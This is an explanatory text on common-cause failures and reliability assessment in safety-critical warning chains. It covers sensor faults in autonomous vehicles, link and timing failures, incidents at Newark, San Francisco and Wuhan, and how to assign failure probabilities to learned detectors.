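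The chance that two programs from the same process both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so on average such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and nearly always more often. The same argument applies to separately trained machine-learning models.

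Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* that two programs may fail together less often if their teams use different methods, because the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. In the example above, if a different tenth of the inputs were hard for each method, with no overlap, the programs would never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of each tenth overlapped, they would fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, still five times the independent figure. The joint failure rate depends on this overlap, which putting the teams in separate offices does not reduce.

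### Diversity in practice

Aircraft makers have put different amounts of diversity into their flight controls. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer from different suppliers, with different processors and separately written software. Boeing gave each of the 777's main flight computers three different processors. All three run the same source code, but each uses a different compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The different processors and compilers protect against a fault in any one of them, but a mistake in the source code would reach every processor.

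Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, call diversity the primary means of dealing with common-cause failures in digital nuclear systems, but warn that it adds complexity and new errors and may not cover every systematic failure. Two different programs, for example, each have their own bugs and need their own updates, and the system needs a rule for resolving disagreements between them.

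Different code also doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification, such as the gas alarm's threshold in the earlier example, because every team would copy it. A second alarm that responds to something else, such as a pressure drop in the gas pipe, could still catch the leak. For the invented chain, the equivalent would be to replace one of the two sensors with one that works on a different physical principle and has its own supplier and maintenance crew. The analyst could then justify a lower β for the sensors, though probably not zero, because the same storm could still affect both.

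## Sensors and the data they deliver

In the invented chain, each sensor has a 0.005 chance of having failed when a hazard arrives. That figure depends partly on whether the failure is obvious. Suppose a camera fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If its picture goes black and a technician replaces it within four hours, the chance that it is not working when a hazard arrives is 0.0004. If it keeps sending its last good image until the monthly test, the chance is 0.0365, about 90 times higher, because the fault lasts half a month on average, like the unnoticed break in the link.

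A dead sensor is also easier for software to handle, because the software can ignore it and call a technician, whereas plausible but wrong data go into the calculation with everything else. An old image of an empty sky is still a valid image, and a detector that processes it correctly will report no hazard.

### Faults in cameras, lidar and radar

Most research on wrong sensor data concerns self-driving cars, which usually carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Software then merges the data into one picture of the surroundings, a step known as sensor fusion. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the known faults of these outward-looking sensors by root cause:

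| Class | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Glare, fog, raindrops on the lens | Fog or rain scatters the laser light | Walls reflect the signal and create ghost objects |
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Weakening laser shortens the range | Failing amplifier weakens detection |
| Calibration | Lens drifts out of focus | A knock turns the unit on its mount | The beam points slightly to one side |
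| Software | The same frame repeats | Data packets go missing or arrive out of order | The list of objects is out of date |
| Synergistic (two causes interact) | Moisture enters through a cracked lens | A worn scanner operates in fog | Heat warps the housing near reflective walls |

Sensor fusion works fairly well when an environmental problem is isolated, such as when sunlight dazzles the camera but the radar still measures distance. Possenti and colleagues argue that fusion can fail for the last three classes.

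Software faults corrupt or delay the data before fusion begins. If a radar scan arrives two seconds late, a car moving at 15 metres per second appears 30 metres from its real position. With a calibration fault, each sensor's data look normal, but the sensors place the same object in different positions. A lidar that has turned by two degrees shifts an object 50 metres away by about 1.7 metres, roughly half a lane's width. Giving one sensor more weight does not fix this unless the software can identify which one has moved. Faults that act together can look like ordinary clutter, so a check designed for single faults may miss them.

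Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit of 94 routines that add these faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Most faults have four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every altered frame, so testers can measure how many faults a monitor catches and how quickly. To simulate a crash in a sensor's driver software, the toolkit repeats the last good frame for a camera but delivers an empty frame for lidar or radar. A check for empty data would therefore catch the lidar and radar crashes but miss the camera's.

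The toolkit has not yet produced any detection figures. The published examples alter one frame per sensor, and nobody has matched the severity levels to measurements from damaged sensors. Possenti and colleagues advise users to treat results as evidence of what a system is sensitive to, not as safety figures.

### What injected faults do to detection and driving

Other researchers have measured losses in detection, mostly by artificially corrupting standard driving recordings. *MambaFusion* (2026) tests a camera-lidar detector on nuScenes-C, a dataset with 20 types of corruption, including bad weather, sensor noise and motion blur. It reports mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. The score was 74.9 on clean data and averaged 68.5 under corruption, a relative loss of 8.5 per cent.

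Under the same corruptions, BEVFusion, an older and widely used design, scored 7.2 points lower than *MambaFusion*. RoboFusion, another design, scored 4.6 points lower but lost almost the same fraction of its clean score, 8.58 per cent. *MambaFusion* therefore beat RoboFusion because its clean score was higher, not because it degraded less. Scores from different benchmarks are harder to compare because the benchmarks use different corruptions and severity levels, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out.

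None of these scores is a probability of failure on demand. An average over 20 corruptions weights each type equally, however rare it is at a particular site, and can hide one condition in which the detector is nearly useless.

The loss also depends on which sensor has the fault. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reports that the detector tolerated blocked cameras as long as the lidar was reliable, but did much worse without lidar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The researchers ran each of 24 faults in 100 simulated traffic scenes and compared Apollo's driving with and without the fault. They counted as violations any collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red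 light or failing to reach the destination.

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned on its mount | 0.6 | Lidar turned on its mount | 95 |
| Camera shifted on its mount | 0.6 | Lidar shifted on its mount | 90.6 |
| Rain on the lens | 10.2 | Rain, snow or mud on the unit | 85.8 |
| Overexposure in strong light | 28.1 | Interference from strong light | 65.7 |
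| Broken lens | 34.2 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |

The numbers are averages over ten repetitions. They do not estimate how often such faults cause trouble on the road, because the test software searched for the most damaging version of each fault, but they are still useful for comparing sensors. Apollo takes obstacle positions mainly from lidar, so a turned lidar puts every obstacle in the wrong place, while a turned camera has little effect. Fusion therefore fails to compensate for calibration faults mainly when they affect the sensor that supplies the positions.

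Tian and colleagues reproduced some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60 per cent of the selected violations recurred when the camera lens was partly covered, 82 per cent when the lidar was turned and 92 per cent when a bright torch dazzled both sensors.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) bypassed the sensors and altered the finished list of surrounding objects that the driving software receives. In all 18,356 simulations, a car crossed a junction without traffic lights. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind strip in the field of view by 4.9, a rotated view by 2.5, and phantom vehicles by 2.2. A delay of 40 simulation steps tripled the odds, but a delay of 20 had no clear effect.

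These figures depend heavily on the scene. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotating it to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the cross traffic. An assessor could not use this study's figure of 2.5 times to estimate the effect of miscalibration at another junction, let alone in a warning chain.

### Why different sensors still fail together

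Even sensors that work on different physical principles are not fully independent. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one example, a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar brakes if any two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times.

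Estimating each probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (tests + 2) avoids treating zero misses as proof of perfection, and gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability 0.000011, or once in about 90,000 encounters. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 100 times as many encounters. But if the misses overlap as much as possible, the vote fails with probability 0.002, or once in 500, so the reduction in test data depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

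Werling and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. Radar and lidar software sometimes struggles to distinguish a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped car even though radio waves and laser light have little in common. Strong light can affect both cameras and lidar, as in the Apollo tests, while rain and snow can degrade all three types of sensor. Rain also makes the road slippery, so a car that detects an obstacle late needs more distance to stop.

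Engineers who test conditions one at a time can miss effects that appear only when conditions are combined. Werling and colleagues show this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a car that juts into the lane. In 100 runs that changed one condition at a time, the car's angle seemed to make no difference, because every test of the angle took place at low speed. In 96 runs that covered all combinations of the conditions, the angle mattered at high speed.

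### A Bayesian network with rain as the common parent

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from conditions to the things they influence. Each item has a table of probabilities for every state of its parents, the items whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any combination. With one arrow from rain to each detector in the invented chain, the rule is:

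P(rain, both detectors miss) = P(rain) × P(detector 1 misses, given rain) × P(detector 2 misses, given rain)

Unlike a fault tree, a network can represent several levels of rain and can treat rain as making a miss more likely but not certain.

Suppose one hazard in ten occurs in rain. Each detector misses 0.11 of hazards in rain and 0.01 in dry weather, so its overall miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02. The illustrative figures for the sensors and links remain 0.005 each.

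| Weather | Share of hazards | One channel misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.0141 |
| All hazards | 1 | 0.030 | 0.0018 |

The chance that both channels miss a hazard is twice the 0.00089 calculated by assuming independence, and rain accounts for 80 per cent of it. The whole chain's probability of failure rises only from 0.0119 to 0.0127, because the operator is still the largest source of failure, but in rain it is 0.025. A beta factor could reproduce the overall figure, but it would not show that the chain misses its target of 0.01 by a wide margin in rain and only narrowly in dry weather.

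Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If detector 1 has missed a hazard, the chance that it was raining rises from 0.1 to 0.011 ÷ 0.02 = 0.55, and the chance that detector 2 missed the same hazard rises from 0.02 to 0.065.

The calculation assumes that rain is the only shared cause of the detectors' misses and that all rain is alike. Suppose half the rainy hazards occur in light rain, where each detector's miss probability is 0.02, and half in heavy rain, where it is 0.20. Each detector's average miss probability in rain is still 0.11, but the probability that both channels miss a hazard is now 0.0026, which exceeds their failure budget of 0.002. A network with too few categories therefore makes the chain look safer than it is.

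A thousand staged hazards with the usual mix of weather would include about 100 in rain. Each detector would miss about 11 of those, enough for a rough estimate of its miss rate in rain. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same hazard only about once, which is too few shared misses to check that independence. Testers should therefore stage far more hazards in rain than the usual weather would provide.

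The direction of the arrows in a causal diagram also affects the choice of remedy. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses invented figures for a camera that misses 5.5 per cent of objects. The camera misses fewer objects in bright images, but only because bright images tend to come from sunny days. An engineer who brightened every image because of that correlation would raise the miss rate to 5.66 per cent. Using the causal effect to move images towards medium brightness instead would lower it to 5.39 per cent.

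### Checks and their cost in false alarms

The simplest checks look for missing or stale data. If every frame has a time stamp and a sequence number, software can catch a frozen camera within seconds, with few false alarms. Checks on data from another site must allow for normal delay, and a tight limit will produce more false alarms. None of these checks can detect a dirty lens or a lidar that has turned out of position. Self-tests can find some of those faults, for instance by measuring a laser's power or looking for blurred patches in an image, but fog may produce much the same result as dirt.

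Cross-checks compare one sensor with another. They make more sense when they compare something both sensors should always see, such as a mast on the horizon, than when they compare hazard reports. In the invented chain, each detector makes about 32 false reports a year, so flagging a fault whenever only one detector reports a hazard would produce about 63 flags a year. Nearly all of them would come from false reports, because a real hazard that only one channel detects would cause a flag less than once a century. Either kind of cross-check is weak against rain, because two sensors that have degraded together may still agree.

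The mast can also be used to monitor calibration. Suppose the software compares the mast's position in both sensors once a minute and flags any difference greater than three standard deviations of the normal measurement error. With normally distributed errors, that gives about 1,400 false flags a year. If the software waits for three such differences in a row, independent errors would cause a false flag only once in about 100 years, but each flag would come two minutes later. False flags would be more frequent in practice because successive errors are not always independent. Heat haze, for example, can shift the image for an hour.

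A two-minute delay from filtering hardly matters for a mount that loosens over weeks. Delay matters more when the same kind of filter is used on hazard reports, because a car at 60 km/h travels more than 8 metres in half a second.

The harm from a false flag also depends on what the software does next. If it only calls a technician, the false flag wastes a visit. If it switches off a healthy channel, the chain's probability of failure rises to 0.04 until someone switches the channel back on. Because either channel can raise the alert, the only benefit of switching off a faulty one is fewer false alarms. In a fused system, however, one turned lidar can corrupt the whole picture, so it may be worth excluding a suspect sensor even if the check is sometimes wrong.

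## Communication links, delay and shared infrastructure

A software filter can cause delay, and so can the link between a sensor and the computer. The invented chain treats each link as either working or broken, with a 0.005 chance of being broken when a hazard arrives. Real links also deliver messages that are wrong, late or out of order.

| Failure | Example in the invented chain | Usual defence | Weakness of the defence |
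|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | An image never arrives | The sensor sends again if the computer does not acknowledge the message | Each repeat takes time, so a loss becomes a delay |
| Corruption | Interference changes part of an image | The sensor adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the computer recalculates it | It misses errors made before the sensor calculates the checksum |
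| Delay | Images queue behind other traffic | The computer rejects messages above a certain age | The computer has no data until a newer message arrives |
| Wrong order | An aircraft's earlier position arrives after its later one, so it seems to fly backwards | Sequence numbers | The computer must either wait for the missing message or do without it |
| Stale data | A fast link delivers an image that the sensor stored a minute ago | A time stamp from the moment of measurement | It depends on the clocks |

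A checksum cannot detect errors introduced before it is computed. In the 1980 NORAD incidents, a checksum computed after the data passed through the faulty chip would have matched the false missile counts.

Stale data are the hardest of these to notice, because the message is intact and may have travelled quickly. The useful measure is data age, the time since the sensor took the reading. Suppose a sensor reports once a second over a link that takes 0.2 seconds. The newest data in the computer are 0.2 seconds old when a message arrives and 1.2 seconds old just before the next one. If one message goes missing, the age reaches 2.2 seconds. A faster link would hardly help, because most of the age comes from the wait between reports.

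### A timing budget

A timing budget divides the time available for a response among the stages of the chain, much as a failure budget divides a probability. Suppose a hazard allows 30 seconds from its first appearance to the response, and the designers reserve 25 of them for the operator. The equipment gets the other five. These figures are illustrative:

| Stage | Average | Slowest one in 100 |
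|---|---|---|
| The sensor takes its next image | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| The link delivers it | 0.3 s | 12 s |
| The detector and computer process it | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |

The averages add up to 1.3 seconds, which is well within the budget. But the link's average combines its usual delay of 0.2 seconds with a much longer one for one hazard in 100, when it first has to restore a dropped connection. That takes 12 seconds and leaves the operator about 17 seconds instead of 25.

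If a late alert counts as a missed one, each link's probability of failure rises from 0.005 to 0.015. If the two links stall independently, the probability that both channels miss a hazard is 0.0016, within their budget of 0.002. If the links share a network and stall together, that probability is 0.011, and the whole chain's probability of failure rises from 0.0119 to about 0.022.

Companies often publish only the typical delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay between its cars and the staff who advise them remotely of 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These medians would be the same if one message in 100 took ten seconds. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators of self-driving vehicles in 2026, found that delays varied and that the companies were deciding for themselves how much delay was dangerous.

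### The clock at Dhahran

Checking the age of data requires a correct clock. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the battery's computer ran, which by then was more than 100 hours.

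After the Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, the software predicted where the object would be a moment later, and the radar looked there to confirm it. The prediction depended on time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. Just as a third has no exact decimal form, 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the computer cut it short by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours, the count had reached 3.6 million:

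3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

If both times in a subtraction contain the same error, the error cancels. Here it did not, because programmers had added a more exact conversion to only some parts of the software. The missile was travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, so an error of 0.34 seconds put the radar's search area 687 metres out of place (Johnston, 2020). *Case Study*, Johnston's paper, adds that the system dismissed the missile as a spurious track.

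The error grew by only about 7 metres an hour, so a short test would have shown almost no error. According to GAO, nobody had expected the Patriot to run continuously for long periods, and nobody had used it against Scuds before. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data that showed some loss of accuracy after eight hours, when the error would have been about 55 metres. The Army corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the computer every few hours would have limited the error, because each restart set the count back to zero.

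The same weakness could affect the invented chain. If a sensor's clock runs ahead of the computer's, old images look newer than they are and pass the check on data age. Testers should therefore run the chain for as long as its users will, then compare its clocks.

### Newark: two lines down at once

A second link protects against the failure of the first only if the two have little in common. Air traffic controllers for Newark airport lost their radar display and radio together twice within two weeks in 2025.

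In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved control of Newark's airspace from New York to Philadelphia, but the computers that processed the radar data stayed in New York. Telecommunications lines carried the results to Philadelphia (FAA, 2025). On 28 April 2025 the controllers lost radar and radio for 90 seconds, which the aviation news outlet AIN (2025) attributed to a burnt copper wire. Radar and radio went down again for about 90 seconds at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, and AIN reported that the primary and redundant communications had both failed. The day before, the transport secretary had said that the FAA had two redundant lines and that both were working. Hit 96.7 reported that the FAA did not immediately explain what had happened to the backup.

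Suppose two lines each go down for 90 seconds once a month. If they fail independently, their outages will overlap about once in 1,200 years. A double failure so soon after the first outage is therefore strong evidence that the lines shared something, even without a public explanation of what it was.

Radar and radio also back each other up. A controller whose screen goes blank can still ask pilots for their positions, and one whose radio fails can still watch the aircraft. At Newark, one telecommunications fault cut off both. In a 90-second outage, an aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than 11 kilometres. Yet two such outages in a month leave the system available more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so an availability target alone would not have revealed the problem.

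The effects lasted much longer than the outages. Some controllers took time off to recover from the stress, which left the facility short-staffed, and the FAA slowed traffic. It later limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction. Its repairs included three new lines from New York, fibre-optic cable in place of copper and a temporary backup system. The FAA also planned to process the radar data in Philadelphia. This would help more than another line, because the controllers' radar would no longer depend on the connection to New York.

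### San Francisco: everyone asks for help at once

Staff who support many decision chains can be a shared point of failure, just as a shared cable can. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the requests for confirmation came in faster than the staff could answer them.

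Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Traffic signals began to go dark at noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal and waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Some of the stops had causes other than the dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

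Outsiders first suspected the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile service, and quoted experts who thought the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, considered this too, but also suggested a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* warned that such a system could turn a shortage of staff into spiralling delays. Waymo's account and the fact that nearly all the cars eventually drove on both support the explanation that requests were poorly managed, although patchy mobile coverage may have slowed some of them.

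Demand only slightly above capacity is enough to produce long waits. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than four minutes. Waiting cars block other cars, which may also ask for help.

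The same surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, the company told a city hearing in March 2026. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A firefighter blocked by a stalled car therefore had trouble getting help at the same time as the car did. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

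The cars generated the requests because Waymo had designed them to do so. By Waymo's account, the rule behind the requests dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It became a problem when the fleet was large and the outage affected much of it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, was therefore only partly right when he told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

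Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Reducing requests is better than only adding staff, but the notice has to reach the cars, so it may not help in a blackout that also cuts off their mobile connection.

### Wuhan: a shared cause that nobody has named

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The stoppage affected at least 100 cars, according to a traffic officer cited in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). The doors opened, but heavy traffic deterred some passengers from getting out. Local media reported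 that some spent nearly two hours in the cars. Police reported no injuries.

The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". One passenger heard an automated message that blamed a "network issue", and his calls to customer service went unanswered. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought communication between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably broken down. Wang (2026) reports the passenger's and Zhu's accounts in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and neither is an investigator's finding.

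Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that it would publish its conclusions. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that an industry-wide safety review had ended in late June, but neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. By September the service had restarted in parts of Wuhan, and Baidu had still not explained the trigger or the repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

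An assessor can still conclude that the cars had a common cause of failure. If 500 cars were on the road and each stalled independently once in 1,000 hours, the fleet would average one stall every two hours, far fewer than 100 in an evening. But the shared cause could be a network, a cloud service, a software update or something else, and each would need a different repair. Adding a second mobile network to every car, for example, would not fix a bad update.

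### Tracing, surges and removal tests

Contracts and network diagrams are weak evidence that two links are separate, because two telephone companies may rent space in the same duct. Assessors need to trace each link physically from the sensor to the computer and list every duct, mast, power supply, network switch, company, clock and support team it depends on. If the invented chain has one cable link and one radio link, for example, the radio mast may send its data on through the trench that holds the cable. Anything on both lists belongs in the fault tree as a shared event, and the beta factor for the two links then has to cover only the remaining shared causes. Companies reroute lines without telling customers, so assessors have to repeat the exercise.

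Assessing a shared service requires an estimate of demand during the emergency, because yearly figures can hide a collapse. For example, a support desk that receives a million requests a year and answers 99.9 per cent of them on time still gives 1,000 late answers. If these all fall on the evening of a blackout that produces 1,500 requests, two-thirds of that evening's requests are answered late. The reliability calculation should therefore use the probability of a timely answer given that a blackout is in progress.

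The most direct test is to switch off the shared service and observe the rest of the chain. A status report that both lines are working, like the one at Newark, does not show that either can carry the load alone. The test should last long enough to drain backup batteries, and it should simultaneously switch off any services that one event could disable together, such as traffic signals and mobile coverage. After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman called for mock disaster drills with city officials. Legal scholars had already proposed in October 2025 that regulators require driverless-taxi companies to take part in emergency simulations, Smart Cities Dive reported.

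Cutting off a controller's radar while aircraft depend on it is unsafe, so some of these tests need a duplicate site or traffic held well clear. Driverless cars are easier to test because engineers can disconnect one on a closed track. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes a draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, that would require a car to control itself sensibly with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Engineers should also test what happens when service returns to a whole fleet, because hundreds of cars reconnecting and requesting help at once could overload the service again.

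## Giving a learned model a failure probability

Each learned detector in the hypothetical chain has an illustrative 0.02 probability of missing a hazard. Repair records can supply failure probabilities for sensors and links, but not for a detector, and engineers have argued for decades over whether any software can have a failure probability. If software can't have one, engineers can't include the detector in the fault tree or compare the whole chain with its target.

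### The dispute over software

Civil aviation does not assign software a failure probability. Instead, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more rigorous development the more harm a failure could cause. The FAA's system safety guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains that testers cannot identify every state of a complex system, or cannot run the huge number of tests required, so developers reduce errors by checking requirements, designs and code. Engineers therefore leave software errors out of an aircraft's fault tree, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* points out. DO-178C warns that the methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a similar warning from the US military's safety standard.

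Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They think the reliability of software can only be 1 or 0, because software does not corrode or suffer from fatigue. They also give examples in which a good test record means little. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without trouble from March 2016 until the last day of February 2020.

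The opposing argument is that a fixed program still receives unpredictable inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) accept that software is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs arrive at random, so its errors also appear at random, with some frequency, which is the number required for the fault tree.

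In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) answers the example of the counter. A Bernoulli process is a series of trials, like coin tosses, that all have the same chance of success and don't affect each other. Testers have to define a trial by its starting state, its input and its outcome. If they reset the program's memory before each trial, no count can build up. If the program will run for months without a reset, or for over 100 hours as the Patriot battery at Dhahran did, short trials are unsuitable. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because the testers failed to sample the dates on which the program would run.

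Both sides accept that no test can establish a failure rate of one in a billion before an aircraft enters service. For more modest targets, Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument. They cite the software-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Its engineers eventually demonstrated this by statistical testing.

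Daniels and Tudor rely instead on nearly 30 years of good service from software built to DO-178C and its predecessor. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) likewise reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in such software. Littlewood and Strigini reply that relying on this record is a statistical argument, but one presented without statistics. The record also depends on how failure is defined, because the flight-control software that contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its requirements specified.

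An answer of 1 or 0 is useless for a learned model, since a detector known to miss two hazards in 100 is plainly not free of errors. The example of the counter matters less here, because a detector that classifies each image separately has no memory to corrupt. The leap-year example matters more, because a detector can fail on any kind of image its testers did not think to include.

Aviation specialists have begun to combine the two approaches. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that learned software should not be treated like classical software, although it calls this a first conclusion from work in progress. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes giving a learned function both a required level of rigour and a permitted failure probability. According to the paper, the European regulator, EASA, considers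 an estimate of that probability necessary but not sufficient.

### A braking aid that reads runway signs

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center shows how to derive a requirement on a learned model from a failure budget. Pai defines the model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This equals the model's generalisation error, which machine-learning researchers estimate by testing the model on examples it has not seen.

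The example is an aid that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network is used to detect No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. An earlier study limited missed signs to 0.0004 per flight, then halved the limit because an average flight passes two signs. Pai uses the result, 0.0002 per taxi operation.

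The aid does not depend on a single image. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second, and the aid has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. A three-second reaction and the braking use up about 66 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the aid examines 12 images. It confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if seven or more images fail. If m is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images fail independently, the binomial formula gives:

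P(missed sign) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(12 − i)

This is the k-out-of-n formula from the earlier calculation, applied to images instead of parts. With m = 0.1, the probability is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget. The probability reaches the budget at m ≈ 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin. On these assumptions, a detector that misses one image in ten is good enough.

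The result depends on the choice of formula and threshold. The earlier study used a different formula, required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. By the binomial formula, an aid with that threshold and miss rate would miss about 0.0004 of signs, twice the budget. With a lower threshold, fewer mistaken detections are also enough to cause a false warning. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

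Testers then need enough images to show that the miss rate is acceptable. Pai wants the rate measured in the test to lie within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with no more than a 0.001 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives the number of images:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

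Because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors, it requires more data than a normal approximation would, as Pai notes. At a miss rate of 0.1, the normal approximation gives about 6,800 images. Both methods require the images to be independent. Twelve consecutive frames of one sign may be little better than one frame, so 26,393 images from about 2,200 approaches would not be enough.

### Twelve images of the same sign

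The binomial formula has the same problem. Pai concedes that the 12 images are not independent, because they are successive frames of one scene. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides the sign a tenth of a second later too.

Pai defends the formula by arguing that it only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent images. Pai also argues that these requirements are the minimum needed, because random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. But a network can meet the requirement for miss rate per image and still miss far too many signs, so the system can exceed its budget if engineers check only that rate.

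A simple calculation, which is not Pai's, shows how little dependence it takes. Suppose a fraction r of all missed images come from approaches in which all 12 images fail together, and the other misses are independent. Then:

P(missed sign) ≈ 0.1r + 0.00005

| Share of misses that come from total failures (r) | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the budget of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | A quarter |
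| 0.15% | 0.0002 | All of it |
| 1% | 0.00105 | About 5 times |
| 10% | 0.01 | About 50 times |
| All | 0.1 | 500 times |

Anything above about 0.15 per cent exhausts the budget. In a test of 26,393 images with a miss rate of 0.1, testers would see about 2,640 misses, and 0.15 per cent of those is about four images. Testing single images therefore cannot distinguish an acceptable aid from an unacceptable one. Testers have to count missed signs over complete approaches, as Pai also requires.

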